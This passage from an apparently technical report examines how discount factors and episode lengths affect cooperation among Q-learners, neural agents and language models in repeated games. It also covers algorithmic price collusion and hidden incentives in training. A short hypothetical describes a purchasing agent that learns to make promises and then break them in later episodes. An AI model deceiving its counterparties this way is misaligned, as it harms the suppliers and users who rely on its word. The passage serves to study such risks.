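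A small network that sees only the last round is like an automaton with few states, while a language model that reads the whole transcript is closer to an unrestricted player. Ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma have 4¹⁰ possible histories, about a million, and the model can in principle respond differently to each. Neyman's results therefore give less reason to expect cooperation from agents with long memories, although such agents may not learn to distinguish so many histories.

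### Episodes of random length

Jiralerspong and Gidel suggest drawing the length of each episode at random, for example from a geometric distribution. Under a geometric distribution, the probability p of another round is the same after every round, so an agent can't tell that the end is near by counting rounds.

Ending episodes at random, with probability p of continuing after each round, restores the continuation probability of the repeated game. With γ = 1 and one step per round, the thresholds of 1/2 for grim trigger and 2/3 for tit-for-tat apply directly to p. Episodes last 1/(1 − p) rounds on average, so these thresholds correspond to average lengths of two and three rounds. If episodes always last exactly two or three rounds, exact maximisers that can keep track of the round number will not cooperate.

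A random length with a known maximum doesn't solve the problem in theory. If an episode can last anywhere from 5 to 15 rounds, an agent that reaches round 15 knows it is the last and has no future rewards to protect by cooperating. The same reasoning then applies to round 14, and so on back to the first round. In practice, a program needs some cap, but it can be so high that agents almost never reach it. With a continuation probability of p = 0.9 and a cap of 100 rounds, about 3 episodes in 100,000 reach the last possible round, so agents get very little practice in exploiting it.

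The prediction for a repeated game depends on what the players know about its length, and researchers can get this wrong. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports a repeated prisoner's dilemma between language models with the standard payoffs. The first version of the paper compared the results with mutual defection, which is the prediction when everyone knows which round is the last. The games lasted at most 15 rounds, but nobody had told the models about that limit. The corrected version treats the game as one of unknown length, in which conditional cooperation can be an equilibrium if players think the game is likely enough to continue. Averaged over blocks of rounds, the models cooperated in 89 to 95 percent of their valid moves through round 15. This is not evidence that they ignored backward induction, because they did not know of a final round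 to reason back from.

Jiralerspong and Gidel suggest that random episode lengths could help, but they don't test the idea. Random lengths make cooperation an equilibrium, but another experiment in their paper suggests that this wouldn't be enough, because the agents still have to find that equilibrium. They trained agents on a prisoner's dilemma with no final round, in which each agent saw only the outcome of the previous round. Against a partner who always played tit-for-tat, the agent learned to cooperate whatever had just happened, so any other partner could exploit it. When two agents learned together, they soon settled on constant defection, although better equilibria existed.

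*Interactive Benchmarks* (2026) tested already trained language models in a repeated trust game, varying the continuation probability so that the expected length ranged from 3.3 to 20 rounds. For most models, the payoff per round peaked at an expected length of about 13 rounds, where cooperation was also near its highest. Longer games helped some models and hurt others, so lengthening an existing shadow of the future doesn't guarantee more cooperation.

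Agents can still learn when episode lengths are random, though the engineer must take some care. For example, *Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths* (2023) presents algorithms for episodes whose lengths are drawn from a fixed distribution.

Even a high γ gives no weight to payoffs after an episode ends. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation* (2026) trains simulated countries with γ = 0.999 and three steps per policy year, one each for proposals, responses and climate action. A payoff one year later therefore has a weight of 0.999³, or about 0.997. If such a simulation always stopped after 100 years, a payoff near the end would still have about 74 percent of its full weight at the start, but a payoff in the following year would have none.

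### What counts as an episode for a language model

Early training from human feedback used the shortest possible episodes. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced InstructGPT, describes the setting as a "bandit environment". The model received a customer's prompt and wrote one response, and a second model, trained on people's comparisons of responses, scored it. The episode ended there, so it never included the customer's next message. In the paper's training objective, γ is the weight on a separate term that maintains the model's skill at predicting ordinary text, not a discount factor.

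A one-response episode doesn't automatically teach a model to be selfish, because the argument about defection applies if the reward is the model's own payoff in the stage game. InstructGPT's reward reflected which responses people preferred, and people may well prefer a fair offer to an exploitative one. A model trained this way can learn to cooperate without any shadow of the future, because cooperation is rewarded directly.

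More recent training often lets the model act many times before the episode ends. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey, contrasts preference training, where the episode has one step, with agentic training, where the model acts over several steps and its environment changes in response. The *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes training one model this way on programming, web search and the use of simulated software services. The training system may pause an unfinished run and resume it later in training, but this doesn't end the episode, because the model continues the same task from the same point.

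The episode still usually covers a single task. *SAPO* (2026) defines it as a finite problem tied to one task instance, and many tasks in this kind of training give a reward only on completion. The number of turns varies widely:

- In *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026), a model solves mathematics problems with the help of tools and may take at most eight steps. Its correct runs contain just over one tool call on average, followed by a final answer.
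- In *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), a programming agent works on one reported software problem until it submits a fix or has taken 50 turns.
- *FC-SWE* (2026), which also trains programming agents, allows 100 interactions per attempt and sets a separate limit on the total number of tokens.

Recorded agent runs on such tasks have similar lengths, although they aren't reinforcement-learning episodes. *SWE-Master* (2026) collected programming runs from two existing models and found that the successful ones mostly took between 20 and 60 turns. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) counted the model's turns in 859,176 runs on a mixture of tasks. About 54 percent had ten turns or fewer, and fewer than 2 percent had more than 100.

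There may be no discounting within the task. *EPO* (2025) sets γ = 1 and gives a single reward of 0 or 1 at the final turn. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) also maximises the expected value of a single, undiscounted reward at the end. These objectives count the outcome of the task in full however many turns it takes, but they give no weight to anything after it, so it would be a mistake to infer from γ alone that the agents are perfectly patient.

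### Dealings that span several tasks

People can mistake the number of turns in an episode for the number of rounds in a repeated game. Suppose a company trains a purchasing agent in episodes of one negotiation each. In each episode, the agent and a simulated supplier exchange 40 messages before they agree on a price. If cooperating means dealing honestly over the whole order, the order is one round, so T = 1 even though the episode has 40 turns.

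Some cooperation can still arise within the negotiation. If the agent lies in its fifth message and the supplier finds out by the tenth, the agent may get a worse price, and the return will include that loss. Training can therefore teach the agent to avoid lies that the supplier discovers before the deal closes, but it doesn't penalize lies that the supplier discovers a week later.

Suppose each order is a separate training episode. The supplier offers a discount worth 100 if the buyer promises to accept late delivery next week, which will cost the buyer 60. The discount raises this episode's return by 100, so training favours making the promise. In next week's episode, breaking the promise saves 60. If the supplier then stopped offering discounts, the buyer would lose 100 on each later order, but those losses would fall in later episodes, so no single return would include both the broken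 promise and its cost.

The training set-up may not include the later supplier. In *When Credit Turns Against Tools*, each batch has 16 prompts, with eight separate attempts at each. If the company trained its purchasing agent the same way, it would run eight negotiations from the same starting point. The supplier in each would know nothing of the other seven, so the agent would never meet a supplier who remembered an earlier order.

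After training, the company might give the agent notes on past orders and let it deal with the same suppliers every day. The way the agent treated suppliers would then affect how they behaved later, as in a repeated game. With 1,000 orders a day, the company would have a lot to lose from a bad reputation, but the training objective would still have put no weight on the next order.

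## Do learning agents cooperate more when their discount factor is higher?

If training never resets and each round takes one step, γ can serve as δ, so raising it should make cooperation easier to sustain. Experiments with simple learning algorithms mostly support this. Agents with a low γ nearly always defect, and many with a high γ cooperate. But cooperation tends to begin at a γ well above the theoretical threshold, and in some experiments it declines again as γ approaches 1. Some learners also cooperate for a reason unrelated to future rewards.

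### How a Q-learner plays a repeated game

Most of these experiments use the simplest form of Q-learning, in which the learner keeps a table with one number for each action in each situation. The number estimates the total discounted payoff from taking that action now and the best actions afterwards. If the learner remembers one round, its situation is what both players did in that round. There are four such situations and two actions, so the table has eight estimates.

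After each round, the learner updates only the estimate for the action it has just taken:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (payoff + γ × highest estimate in the next situation)

The learning rate α sets how far one round moves the estimate: with α = 0.15, the new information gets a weight of 15 percent. The learner usually takes the action with the higher estimate, but sometimes it explores by picking at random. Without exploration, it might never update its estimate for an action it has stopped using, even if that action would now give a high reward.

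Future payoffs enter the update only through γ. At γ = 0, each estimate is a running average of immediate payoffs. The learner treats its partner as part of the environment and doesn't model it as another learner. That environment keeps changing as the partner updates its own table.

### Algorithms and people at four discount factors

Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Cooperation*, had pairs of Q-learners play a prisoner's dilemma that paid 25 each for mutual defection, 50 to a lone defector and 12 to the player who cooperated with one. They varied the payoff for mutual cooperation (32, 40 or 48) and the discount factor (0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 0.95). In the main version, the learners remembered one round and had a learning rate (α) of 0.15, and their exploration rate fell toward zero during training.

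Each pair trained in one unbroken game. Training stopped once neither learner's preferred actions had changed for 100 million rounds, or after a billion rounds in total. The researchers then froze both tables and measured cooperation over another 1,000 rounds. They did this with 1,000 pairs for every combination of settings.

For comparison, they used laboratory experiments in which people played the same games with a random ending. They took some of the data from earlier studies and collected the rest from 240 new participants. The table shows the average cooperation rates, with the algorithms first and people second.

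| Discount factor | Mutual cooperation pays 32 | Mutual cooperation pays 40 | Mutual cooperation pays 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0% / 8% | 0% / 21% | 3% / 45% |
| 0.75 | 0% / 19% | 0.4% / 60% | 31% / 68% |
| 0.90 | 9% / 36% | 39% / 80% | 66% / 89% |
| 0.95 | 38% / 52% | 55% / 83% | 60% / 88% |

Both groups respond strongly to the discount factor. Across all the learning rates and exploration levels that Kasberger and colleagues tried with one-round memory, a 0.1 increase in the discount factor was associated with an increase in cooperation of about 9 percentage points.

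However, the algorithms need a discount factor or a payoff for cooperation well above the theoretical minimum before they cooperate. Grim trigger can sustain cooperation at discount factors of at least 0.72 with the lowest payoff for cooperation, 0.40 with the middle one and 0.08 with the highest. When mutual cooperation pays 40, the middle payoff, a discount factor of 0.75 is almost twice the threshold. Under those conditions, people cooperated in 60 percent of rounds and the algorithms in less than 0.5 percent.

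This is partly because the algorithms hardly ever learned grim trigger in these games. *Q-Learning to Cooperate* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2018), a preliminary report on similar experiments, suggests why. While both learners still explore, one random defection sets off a punishment that lasts until further random moves end it. Grim trigger therefore greatly lowers a learner's payoff during training, even if it would work well between players who never make mistakes.

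Many of the algorithms learned win-stay-lose-shift instead, which cooperates if both players made the same choice in the last round and defects otherwise. Two players who follow it punish a defection with one round of mutual defection and then start cooperating again. This milder punishment needs a higher discount factor. The defector gains 50 − R at once and loses R − 25 in the next round, where R is the payoff for mutual cooperation, so the threshold is (50 − R)/(R − 25). For R = 40 that is 0.67, and for R = 48 it is 0.09. For R = 32 the gain of 18 exceeds the loss of 7, so no discount factor is high enough. (Kasberger and colleagues call win-stay-lose-shift an equilibrium at R = 32 and a discount factor of 0.95, which this arithmetic contradicts.)

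Cooperation begins only above even these higher thresholds. At R = 40, the algorithms still almost always defected at a discount factor of 0.75. Calvano and colleagues found a similar gap with one-round memory. In their example, grim trigger needs a discount factor of 1/3 and win-stay-lose-shift needs 1/2, but cooperation began to appear only at around 2/3.

### How exploration and memory change the result

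The effect of the discount factor depends on how thoroughly the learners explore. In the main version, a learner tries each entry of its table at random about 20 times during training. Kasberger and colleagues also ran versions in which it does so 1,000 times. The cooperation rates below are calculated from the differences they report between algorithms and people.

| Discount factor | Pays 32, more exploration | Pays 40, more exploration | Pays 48, more exploration |
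|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 0% | 0% | 27% |
| 0.90 | 0% | 20% | 81% |
| 0.95 | 8% | 85% | 91% |

More exploration makes the learners respond more strongly to incentives. At R = 40, increasing the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.95 raises cooperation from 20 to 85 percent. At R = 32, where win-stay-lose-shift cannot deter defection, most of the cooperation seen with less exploration disappears. At the two highest rewards and a discount factor of 0.95, the algorithms cooperate slightly more than people.

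Longer memory mattered less. Learners that remembered two or three rounds also cooperated more at higher discount factors, but at the lower exploration level they often cooperated less than learners with one-round memory. Longer memory makes more strategies possible, but it also gives the learner more estimates to get right. The table of estimates has 8 entries with one round of memory, 32 with two and 128 with three.

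The amount of training can also affect cooperation. In many settings, Calvano and colleagues found cooperation above 90 percent after training that typically took 150,000 to 200,000 rounds. They say cooperation hardly exceeded 30 percent in earlier studies, including Waltman and Kaymak's (2008) study of Q-learning firms that choose how much to produce. They suspect their learners cooperated more because they trained for more rounds and explored more.

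### Why cooperation can fall when γ is very high

At R = 48, cooperation in the main version drops from 66 to 60 percent as the discount factor rises from 0.9 to 0.95. Kasberger and colleagues trace the drop to a previously undocumented strategy, which they call win-shift-lose-shift. Learners that follow it cooperate only if both players defected in the previous round. When two of them play each other, they alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so they cooperate half the time. The share of learners that adopt the strategy rises from 56 percent at a discount factor of 0.9 to 64 percent at 0.95.

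A player who defects in a cooperative round gets 50 instead of 48. Both players defect in the next round, as they would have done anyway, and the cycle continues. So the threat of punishment does not sustain this cooperation, even though such cooperation appears most often in learners with a high γ.

Two learners can fall into this pattern if mutual defection lowers both their estimates for defecting at about the same time. Both then try cooperating after a round of mutual defection, get 48 each, and raise their estimates for cooperating in that situation. By the time exploration stops, neither has learned accurately what would follow if it defected while the other cooperated. The pattern becomes less common when the learners keep exploring in at least 5 percent of rounds, but it does not disappear.

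Calvano and colleagues also found that cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma rose with the discount factor up to about 0.95 and could then fall. They conjecture that a higher discount factor changes the speed of learning when α stays fixed. The update rule shows how this could happen. Suppose a learner cooperates in every round and gets 3 each time. The true value is then 3/(1 − γ), and each update closes a fraction α(1 − γ) of the gap between the learner's estimate and that value. With α = 0.15, that is 1.5 percent at γ = 0.9 and 0.15 percent at γ = 0.99, so the learner with γ = 0.99 needs about ten times as many updates to get equally close.

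Cooperation does not always decline at the highest discount factors. Kasberger and colleagues report that in the same Italian team's later experiments with pricing algorithms, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), collusion also did not rise steadily with the discount factor, but it did rise at relatively high values. In the prisoner's dilemma with more exploration, cooperation likewise kept rising as the discount factor increased to 0.95, at all three rewards. A very high γ can therefore make good strategies harder to learn without making them less rewarding.

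### Other games and other learners

Schaefer (2022), in *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, looked for a formula that predicts where cooperation begins. His Q-learners remember one round and explore at a constant rate between 1 and 10 percent. He counts a pair as cooperative if it returns to cooperation after mutual defection and never settles into one player repeatedly exploiting the other.

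Schaefer borrows a model of evolution in which strategies spread through a population when they earn more than average. A population that mixes grim trigger with constant defection moves towards one or the other, depending on the initial shares. He calculates how strongly the game pulls the population in each direction and takes the ratio of the two pulls. In his simulations, cooperation starts to appear when this ratio comes close to

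δ/(1 − δ) × K(α) × ε

where ε is the exploration rate and K(α) is a correction for the learning rate, which he estimates from the simulations. The first term is the combined weight of all later rounds, which is 1 at δ = 0.5, 9 at δ = 0.9 and 19 at δ = 0.95. Since the pulls themselves also depend on δ and on all four payoffs, the formula gives no single threshold that holds for every game.

One of those payoffs is what a player gets when exploited. It doesn't appear in the condition for grim trigger to be an equilibrium, because a player who expects the partner to cooperate never receives it. But a learner receives it many times while finding out whether cooperation is worthwhile. Calvano and colleagues found that changing this payoff alone had a large effect on cooperation.

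Schaefer says that he found the pattern in simulations and has not proved it as a theorem. The pattern carries over to people to some extent. Across laboratory experiments, the correlation between human cooperation rates and those of Q-learners in similar games was consistently above 0.8. This is compatible with the gap that Kasberger and colleagues found, because people can cooperate more than algorithms in every game and still cooperate most in the games where algorithms cooperate most.

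Ding, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Cooperation in Two-agent Repeated Games with Reinforcement Learning*, studied how cooperation breaks down when γ is lowered. Their two Q-learners also remember one round. With a high γ and a low learning rate, both learned something close to win-stay-lose-shift and cooperated at a high rate. As γ fell or the learning rate rose, this behavior became unstable and constant defection took over. Before that happened, the learners became more tolerant of each other's defections. In these simulations, such tolerance is a warning sign that cooperation may break down, because a learner loses less by defecting against a tolerant partner.

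Neural networks respond less predictably. In *Oases of Cooperation*, Barnett and Burden (2022) trained two common algorithms, DQN (Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table) and PPO, on the standard prisoner's dilemma, varying γ together with the learning rate. Each episode lasted 100 rounds, and the agents could see its full history.

Against a partner that always played tit-for-tat, agents often learned either to always cooperate or to always defect, depending on the discount factor and the learning rate. Barnett and Burden wanted agents that would cooperate without being easy to exploit, so they also used a partner that played tit-for-tat until a random round and then defected for the rest of the episode. Against this second partner, some agents learned a policy that chose the same move as tit-for-tat in up to 85 percent of sampled situations. For DQN, whether this happened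 depended mainly on the learning rate. For PPO, the closest match to tit-for-tat came at γ = 0.96 with a learning rate of 0.0001. At the neighbouring settings of γ = 0.95 and a learning rate of 0.0003, the policy had no relation to tit-for-tat.

When two such agents learned together, DQN agents nearly always ended up defecting and PPO agents defected most of the time. Cooperation occurred only in small, isolated ranges of settings, the "oases" of the title. Raising the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.96 changes an agent's incentives very little in a game whose threshold is 1/2, so the sharp differences must come from the learning process.

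### Cooperation without any weight on the future

Learners can also cooperate when the future has no influence on them. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, analysed Q-learners that have no memory of earlier rounds and so cannot punish a defection. Each learner keeps only two estimates, one for cooperating and one for defecting. Even if γ is above zero, the update adds the same future term whichever action the learner took. Yet two of these learners can cooperate most of the time, through a process that Banchio and Mantegazza call spontaneous coupling.

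For example, suppose learners A and B play with γ = 0 and the standard payoffs, each with a learning rate of 0.1. They have been cooperating for a while, so both estimate the value of cooperating at 3. A has recently defected at random a few times and got 5 each time, which raised its estimate for defecting to 3.2. B's estimate for defecting is 2.5. From here on, neither explores, and each takes the action with the higher estimate.

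| Round | A's estimates: cooperate, defect | B's estimates: cooperate, defect | A's move | B's move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00, 3.20 | 3.00, 2.50 | defect | cooperate |
| 2 | 3.00, 3.38 | 2.70, 2.50 | defect | cooperate |
| 3 | 3.00, 3.54 | 2.43, 2.50 | defect | defect |
| 4 | 3.00, 3.29 | 2.43, 2.35 | defect | cooperate |
| 5 | 3.00, 3.46 | 2.19, 2.35 | defect | defect |
| 6 | 3.00, 3.21 | 2.19, 2.22 | defect | defect |
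| 7 | 3.00, 2.99 | 2.19, 2.09 | cooperate | cooperate |

At first A gains by defecting. B gets 0 for cooperating, so its estimate for cooperation falls until defection looks better. Once B defects too, A earns only 1 per round, and its estimate for defection drops. A's estimate for cooperation stays at 3, because A updates it only when it cooperates. That estimate dates from when B was cooperating; in round 6, cooperating would have earned A nothing. By round 7, both learners prefer cooperation again, and they keep cooperating until random experiments push one learner's estimate for defection back above its estimate for cooperation.

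B switches to defection only because its own payoffs are low, and it doesn't know what A did. A returns to cooperation only because it compares two averages, one of them out of date. The moves resemble retaliation and a response to punishment, but neither learner expects its present move to affect later rounds, and with γ = 0 neither would give those rounds any weight. Either one would learn to defect against a partner with a fixed policy.

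This explanation also makes different predictions from the shadow of the future. A learner that explores often enough keeps both estimates up to date. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) notes that, in Banchio and Mantegazza's formula, time spent cooperating falls to zero once exploration exceeds a threshold that depends on the payoffs. A learner can also keep both estimates up to date by updating them after every round, using the payoff that the other action would have earned. In the example, the payoff used to update the estimate for defecting would then always be at least one point higher than the payoff used for cooperating, and both learners would settle on defection. Banchio and Mantegazza prove more generally that learners that update all their estimates at the same speed do not fall into these cycles.

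The same process can keep prices high. Banchio and Mantegazza show that it explains an experiment by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, in which competing pricing algorithms settled on prices above the competitive level without any system of reward and punishment. As Kasberger and colleagues recount, prices in that experiment quickly fell to the one-round equilibrium when the algorithms also updated their estimates for prices they had not chosen.

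### What a cooperation rate measures

We can therefore infer little from a single cooperation rate about how much a learner values the future. Garrido-Merchán argues that the rate depends on three features of the set-up at least as much as on the learning algorithm: how much of the past the policy can use, the discount factor, and whether the agents share a source of randomness. Shared randomness, such as a common random seed, lets agents coordinate on outcomes they couldn't reach separately, for example by using the same coin toss to decide who gives way. A researcher who compares an agent with memory to one without is therefore comparing two sets of possible strategies, and only partly two ways of learning.

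In experiments, how often learning agents cooperate depends on the discount factor and on how much they have explored. With the same algorithm, payoffs and memory, Kasberger and colleagues' learners cooperated in 3 or 66 percent of rounds depending on the discount factor. At R = 32 and a discount factor of 0.95, they cooperated in 38 or 8 percent of rounds depending on how much they had explored. Spontaneous coupling also limits how far equilibrium analysis can go. Players without memory can sustain only mutual defection in equilibrium, as Garrido-Merchán correctly argues, but Banchio and Mantegazza's learners never reach an equilibrium. If someone froze the policies of the two learners in the example at round 7, each would cooperate forever with any partner, including one who always defected.

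Agents' behavior after a defection helps to tell these cases apart. Kasberger and colleagues report that, in pricing experiments by Calvano's team and by Klein, after one algorithm undercut the other, prices dropped and then gradually rose. Algorithms that punish defection would behave this way. Cooperation that increases with γ is weaker evidence of punishment, because win-shift-lose-shift, which does not punish defection, also becomes more common at high discount factors.

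Even in the clearest of these results, γ serves as the repeated game's δ. In the main experiments by Kasberger, Calvano, Schaefer, Ding and their colleagues, one step is one round and the game never resets during training. Kasberger and colleagues use a single symbol for the chance of another round in the human experiments and for the discount in the algorithms' update rule, which is reasonable here. The results show that learners often cooperate more when the training objective gives more weight to later rounds, but not what a learner with γ = 0.95 would do if every episode ended after one round.

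None of these experiments varies only the length of an episode, though two versions run by Kasberger and colleagues come fairly close. In the first, games ended at random and the same two learners then started a new one. Cooperation was similar to that in the unbroken game. In the second, the learners met a new partner from a group of ten after each game. Cooperation stayed below 10 percent except at a discount factor of 0.95 with the two higher rewards, and grim trigger became the main cooperative strategy. But the discount factor also set the average length of a game, from 2 rounds at 0.5 to 20 at 0.95, so the experiment can't separate the effect of length from that of the discount.

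Barnett and Burden replaced their fixed episodes of 100 rounds with episodes that ended on a random round between 1 and 100, which made the ending harder to predict and shortened the average episode. Neither this change nor removing the signal that marks the end of an episode made two learning agents more cooperative. If every length was equally likely, an agent in the first round had a 99 percent chance of another, so a lack of future rounds is unlikely to explain the defection. A direct test would change only the number of rounds before a reset and keep γ, the payoffs, the agents' memory and the total number of training rounds the same.

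## Can an agent trained on short episodes still act with the future in mind?

An agent whose training episodes last one round never receives a reward for protecting later rounds. That describes the training objective, and it leaves open what the trained agent will do when it meets a partner who remembers. Suppose training on single rounds of the standard dilemma has taught an agent to defect. At least three rules fit what it has learned:

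- Defect whenever this game comes up.
- Choose whatever earns most in the present round.
- Choose whatever earns most over all the rounds there will be.

In a one-round episode, all three rules lead to defection and earn the same reward, so training does not favour any of them. Their results differ only after training, for example if the agent faces a partner who plays grim trigger and each round has a 90 percent chance of being followed by another. An agent that maximises its total payoff will then cooperate and earn 30 points on average, while one that always defects or considers only the present round will earn 14.

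Which rule the agent follows depends on what else it has learned. A small network trained from scratch on single rounds has never received input about a later round, so it has little basis for learning a rule about total payoffs. A language model has processed a lot of text about promises, reputations and repeated games before reinforcement learning, and its prompt can include how long a relationship is likely to last.

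### Models that know how likely the next round is

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models: Evidence from Evolutionary Game Theory*, had language models play repeated rounds of the standard prisoner's dilemma, with a chance that the match would end after each round. Before each move, they gave the model that probability, the payoffs and the history of the match, told it to maximise its total score, and asked for a short reason followed by a move. Most of their tournaments began with two copies each of twelve players: ten standard strategies, including tit-for-tat and grim trigger, plus one model from OpenAI and one from Google. Every player met every other, and over five phases those that scored well gained copies at the expense of the rest.

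The ending probabilities were 10, 25 and 75 percent, which correspond to a δ of 0.9, 0.75 and 0.25. Grim trigger and tit-for-tat can both sustain cooperation at the two higher values of δ, and neither can at 0.25. The models cooperated at these rates:

| Model | 10% chance of ending | 25% chance of ending | 75% chance of ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 63.1% | 47.3% | not tested |
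| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 80.9% | 80.2% | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.2% | 76.8% | 2.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 87.6% | 87.1% | 95.7% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash behaved much as the theory of δ suggests. GPT-4o mini cooperated most in the tournament where it had least to gain from cooperating, and had died out by the third phase. Gemini ended that tournament with 16 of the 24 places, and a version of tit-for-tat that opens with defection took the other eight. Claude 3 Haiku played only in a separate tournament with a 10 percent chance of ending, where it cooperated in 95.8 percent of moves.

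These rates are rough because Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, and the mix of opponents changed as strategies died out. Matches with a 75 percent chance of ending after each round last 1.33 rounds on average, so the cooperation rate there mostly reflects opening moves. In longer matches, it also reflects how a model responded to partners who had defected. Still, the fall from 77 to 2 percent is too large for these problems to explain easily.

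To find out whether the models considered the horizon, Payne and Alloui-Cros had two other language models classify a tenth of the nearly 32,000 reasons. Gemini's reasons mentioned the horizon, explicitly or implicitly, in 65 percent of cases when the chance of ending was 10 percent, in 55 percent when it was 25 percent and in 99 percent when it was 75 percent. For the OpenAI models, the shares were 58, 43 and 30 percent, the last based on only ten reasons. (The overall shares in the paper, 94 percent for Gemini and 76 percent for OpenAI, are higher than this breakdown implies.)

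A model can mention the horizon without acting on it. At a 25 percent chance of ending, Gemini cooperated in 62.5 percent of the sampled moves where it mentioned the horizon and in 81.6 percent of those where it didn't. The OpenAI models cooperated at about the same rate in both cases, 82 percent when they mentioned it and 78 percent when they didn't. In one case, GPT-4o mini noted the 75 percent chance that the game would end and then cooperated to build trust in case it continued.

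### Models that know the discount factor

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gave models a discount factor directly. Nine copies of a model played a donation game, in which a donor can give up 1 so that the recipient gains 5. No pair met more than once, so a recipient could never return the help. Instead, it sent everyone a message about what the donor had done, and later donors could use these messages to decide whom to help.

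Zhu and colleagues write the discount factor as γ, but it is a game discount in this report's terms, because it is part of the game described to a model that has already finished training. Players alternate between giving and receiving. A donor gives up 1 now and, if the donation protects their good reputation, receives 5 on their next turn, which is worth 5γ today. Cooperation can therefore be worthwhile when γ is at least 1/5. The expected return on a donation is only 0.5 when γ is 0.1, but 2.5 when γ is 0.5.

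| Model | Discount factor 0.1 | Discount factor 0.5 | Discount factor 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning on | 0% | 80% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 1% | 97% | 98% |
| Qwen3-235B | 4% | 36% | 69% |
| Kimi K2 | 52% | 65% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning off | 27% | 90% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 24% | 1% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50% | 62% | 60% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 100% | 99% |

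DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning and o4-mini changed their behaviour on the correct side of the threshold. GPT-4o mini again cooperated however much future payoffs counted. Each figure averages five runs, and some models varied widely between runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

In another comparison, Zhu and colleagues told some groups that the game would last a known number of rounds and others that it would never end, but stopped both games after 36 rounds. With public messages and a discount factor of 0.99, the first four models in the table cooperated in at most 2 percent of rounds when the game had a known end, and in 69 to 100 percent when it was described as endless. Both games lasted the same number of rounds, so the difference came from the description.

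However, even with a discount factor of 0.99, those four models never cooperated without the public messages. Without those messages, later donors could not learn of a defection, so a model lost nothing later by defecting.

### Reasoning or recall?

The prisoner's dilemma appears in many textbooks, usually with these payoffs. A model could produce Gemini's results by repeating a lesson from its training text that players should cooperate if the game will probably continue and defect if it won't.

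Payne and Alloui-Cros argue against this explanation. The models faced unfamiliar opponents, including each other, in games of uncertain length. Models that had presumably learned from the same literature played differently, and their stated reasons varied with their moves. But a simple memorised rule also works against unfamiliar opponents, and differences in later training could lead two models to apply different lessons from the same literature. The prompt could also influence the stated reason and the move separately.

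Better evidence comes from a mistake Gemini made in a match with a 75 percent chance of ending after each round. It calculated an expected length of four rounds, when the correct figure is 1.33, and said it cooperated because the match would be long. This suggests that the calculation affected the move, although it is a single case. Gemini also cited tit-for-tat's record of success in repeated games, so it probably relied on both recall and calculation.

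In an example from Zhu and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.1 valued cooperation at about 2 and defection at about −0.333, using a discount factor of 0.5. Both values are right if a donor who defects once keeps donating afterwards but never receives anything again. The model could not have got them just by repeating a memorised slogan about the shadow of the future.

However, the main prompts in that experiment also explained the game's equilibria. When Zhu and colleagues removed this explanation at a discount factor of 0.99, DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning and o4-mini still cooperated in every round, but the cooperation rate fell from 73 to 46 percent for Kimi K2 and from 94 to 58 percent for Llama 4 Maverick. They don't report the same test at 0.1 or 0.5, so it is unclear whether the models would have found the threshold without the explanation.

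Changing the payoffs would be a harder test. If mutual defection paid 2.5 instead of 1, grim trigger would sustain cooperation only with a δ of at least 0.8. With a 25 percent chance of the game ending after each round, cooperation would be worth 12 points and defection 12.5. With a 10 percent chance, cooperation would be worth 30 and defection 27.5. A model that calculates these values should cooperate only in the longer game, whereas one that repeats the textbook lesson would probably cooperate in both.

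An agent trained on short episodes can still cooperate in ways that training never rewarded, either by recalling that cooperation can pay in repeated games or by calculating the future payoffs itself. The difference matters more outside the laboratory, where a model that only recalls the lesson may fail to apply it to a dispute over delivery dates that nobody has labelled a prisoner's dilemma.

### Influence that carries over between episodes

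An agent can also come to act in ways that improve later episodes without any information about the future. This can happen when its actions in one episode affect the next and another part of the training process rewards the result.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this possibility in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, using learners whose objective covered a single step but whose actions changed the situation they would face in the next step. The test resembled a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own past choices.

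Suppose each episode lasts one round with the standard payoffs, and the partner repeats whatever the agent did in the previous episode. An agent that always cooperates earns 3 per episode, and one that always defects earns 1. But in any episode the partner's move is already fixed, so defecting earns 1 or 2 points more than cooperating. An algorithm that uses only the current episode's reward will therefore train the agent to defect.

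Population-based training adds an outer loop. Several learners train in parallel, and the program periodically replaces the worst performers with copies of the best. Over 100 episodes, a learner that keeps cooperating collects about 300 points and one that keeps defecting collects about 100. The program therefore copies the cooperator, although no single episode rewarded cooperation. Krueger and colleagues found that an outer loop of this kind could lead learners with a one-step objective to give up immediate reward for later benefit. The outcome depends on whether selection between learners is stronger than the incentive to defect within episodes.

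They also proposed a remedy: moving the learners between environments so that none inherits the results of its own actions. In the example, each learner would then face the previous move of some other learner. If a share c of the learners cooperate, a cooperator earns 3c on average and a defector earns 1 + 4c, which is always more. The outer loop would therefore favour defection too.

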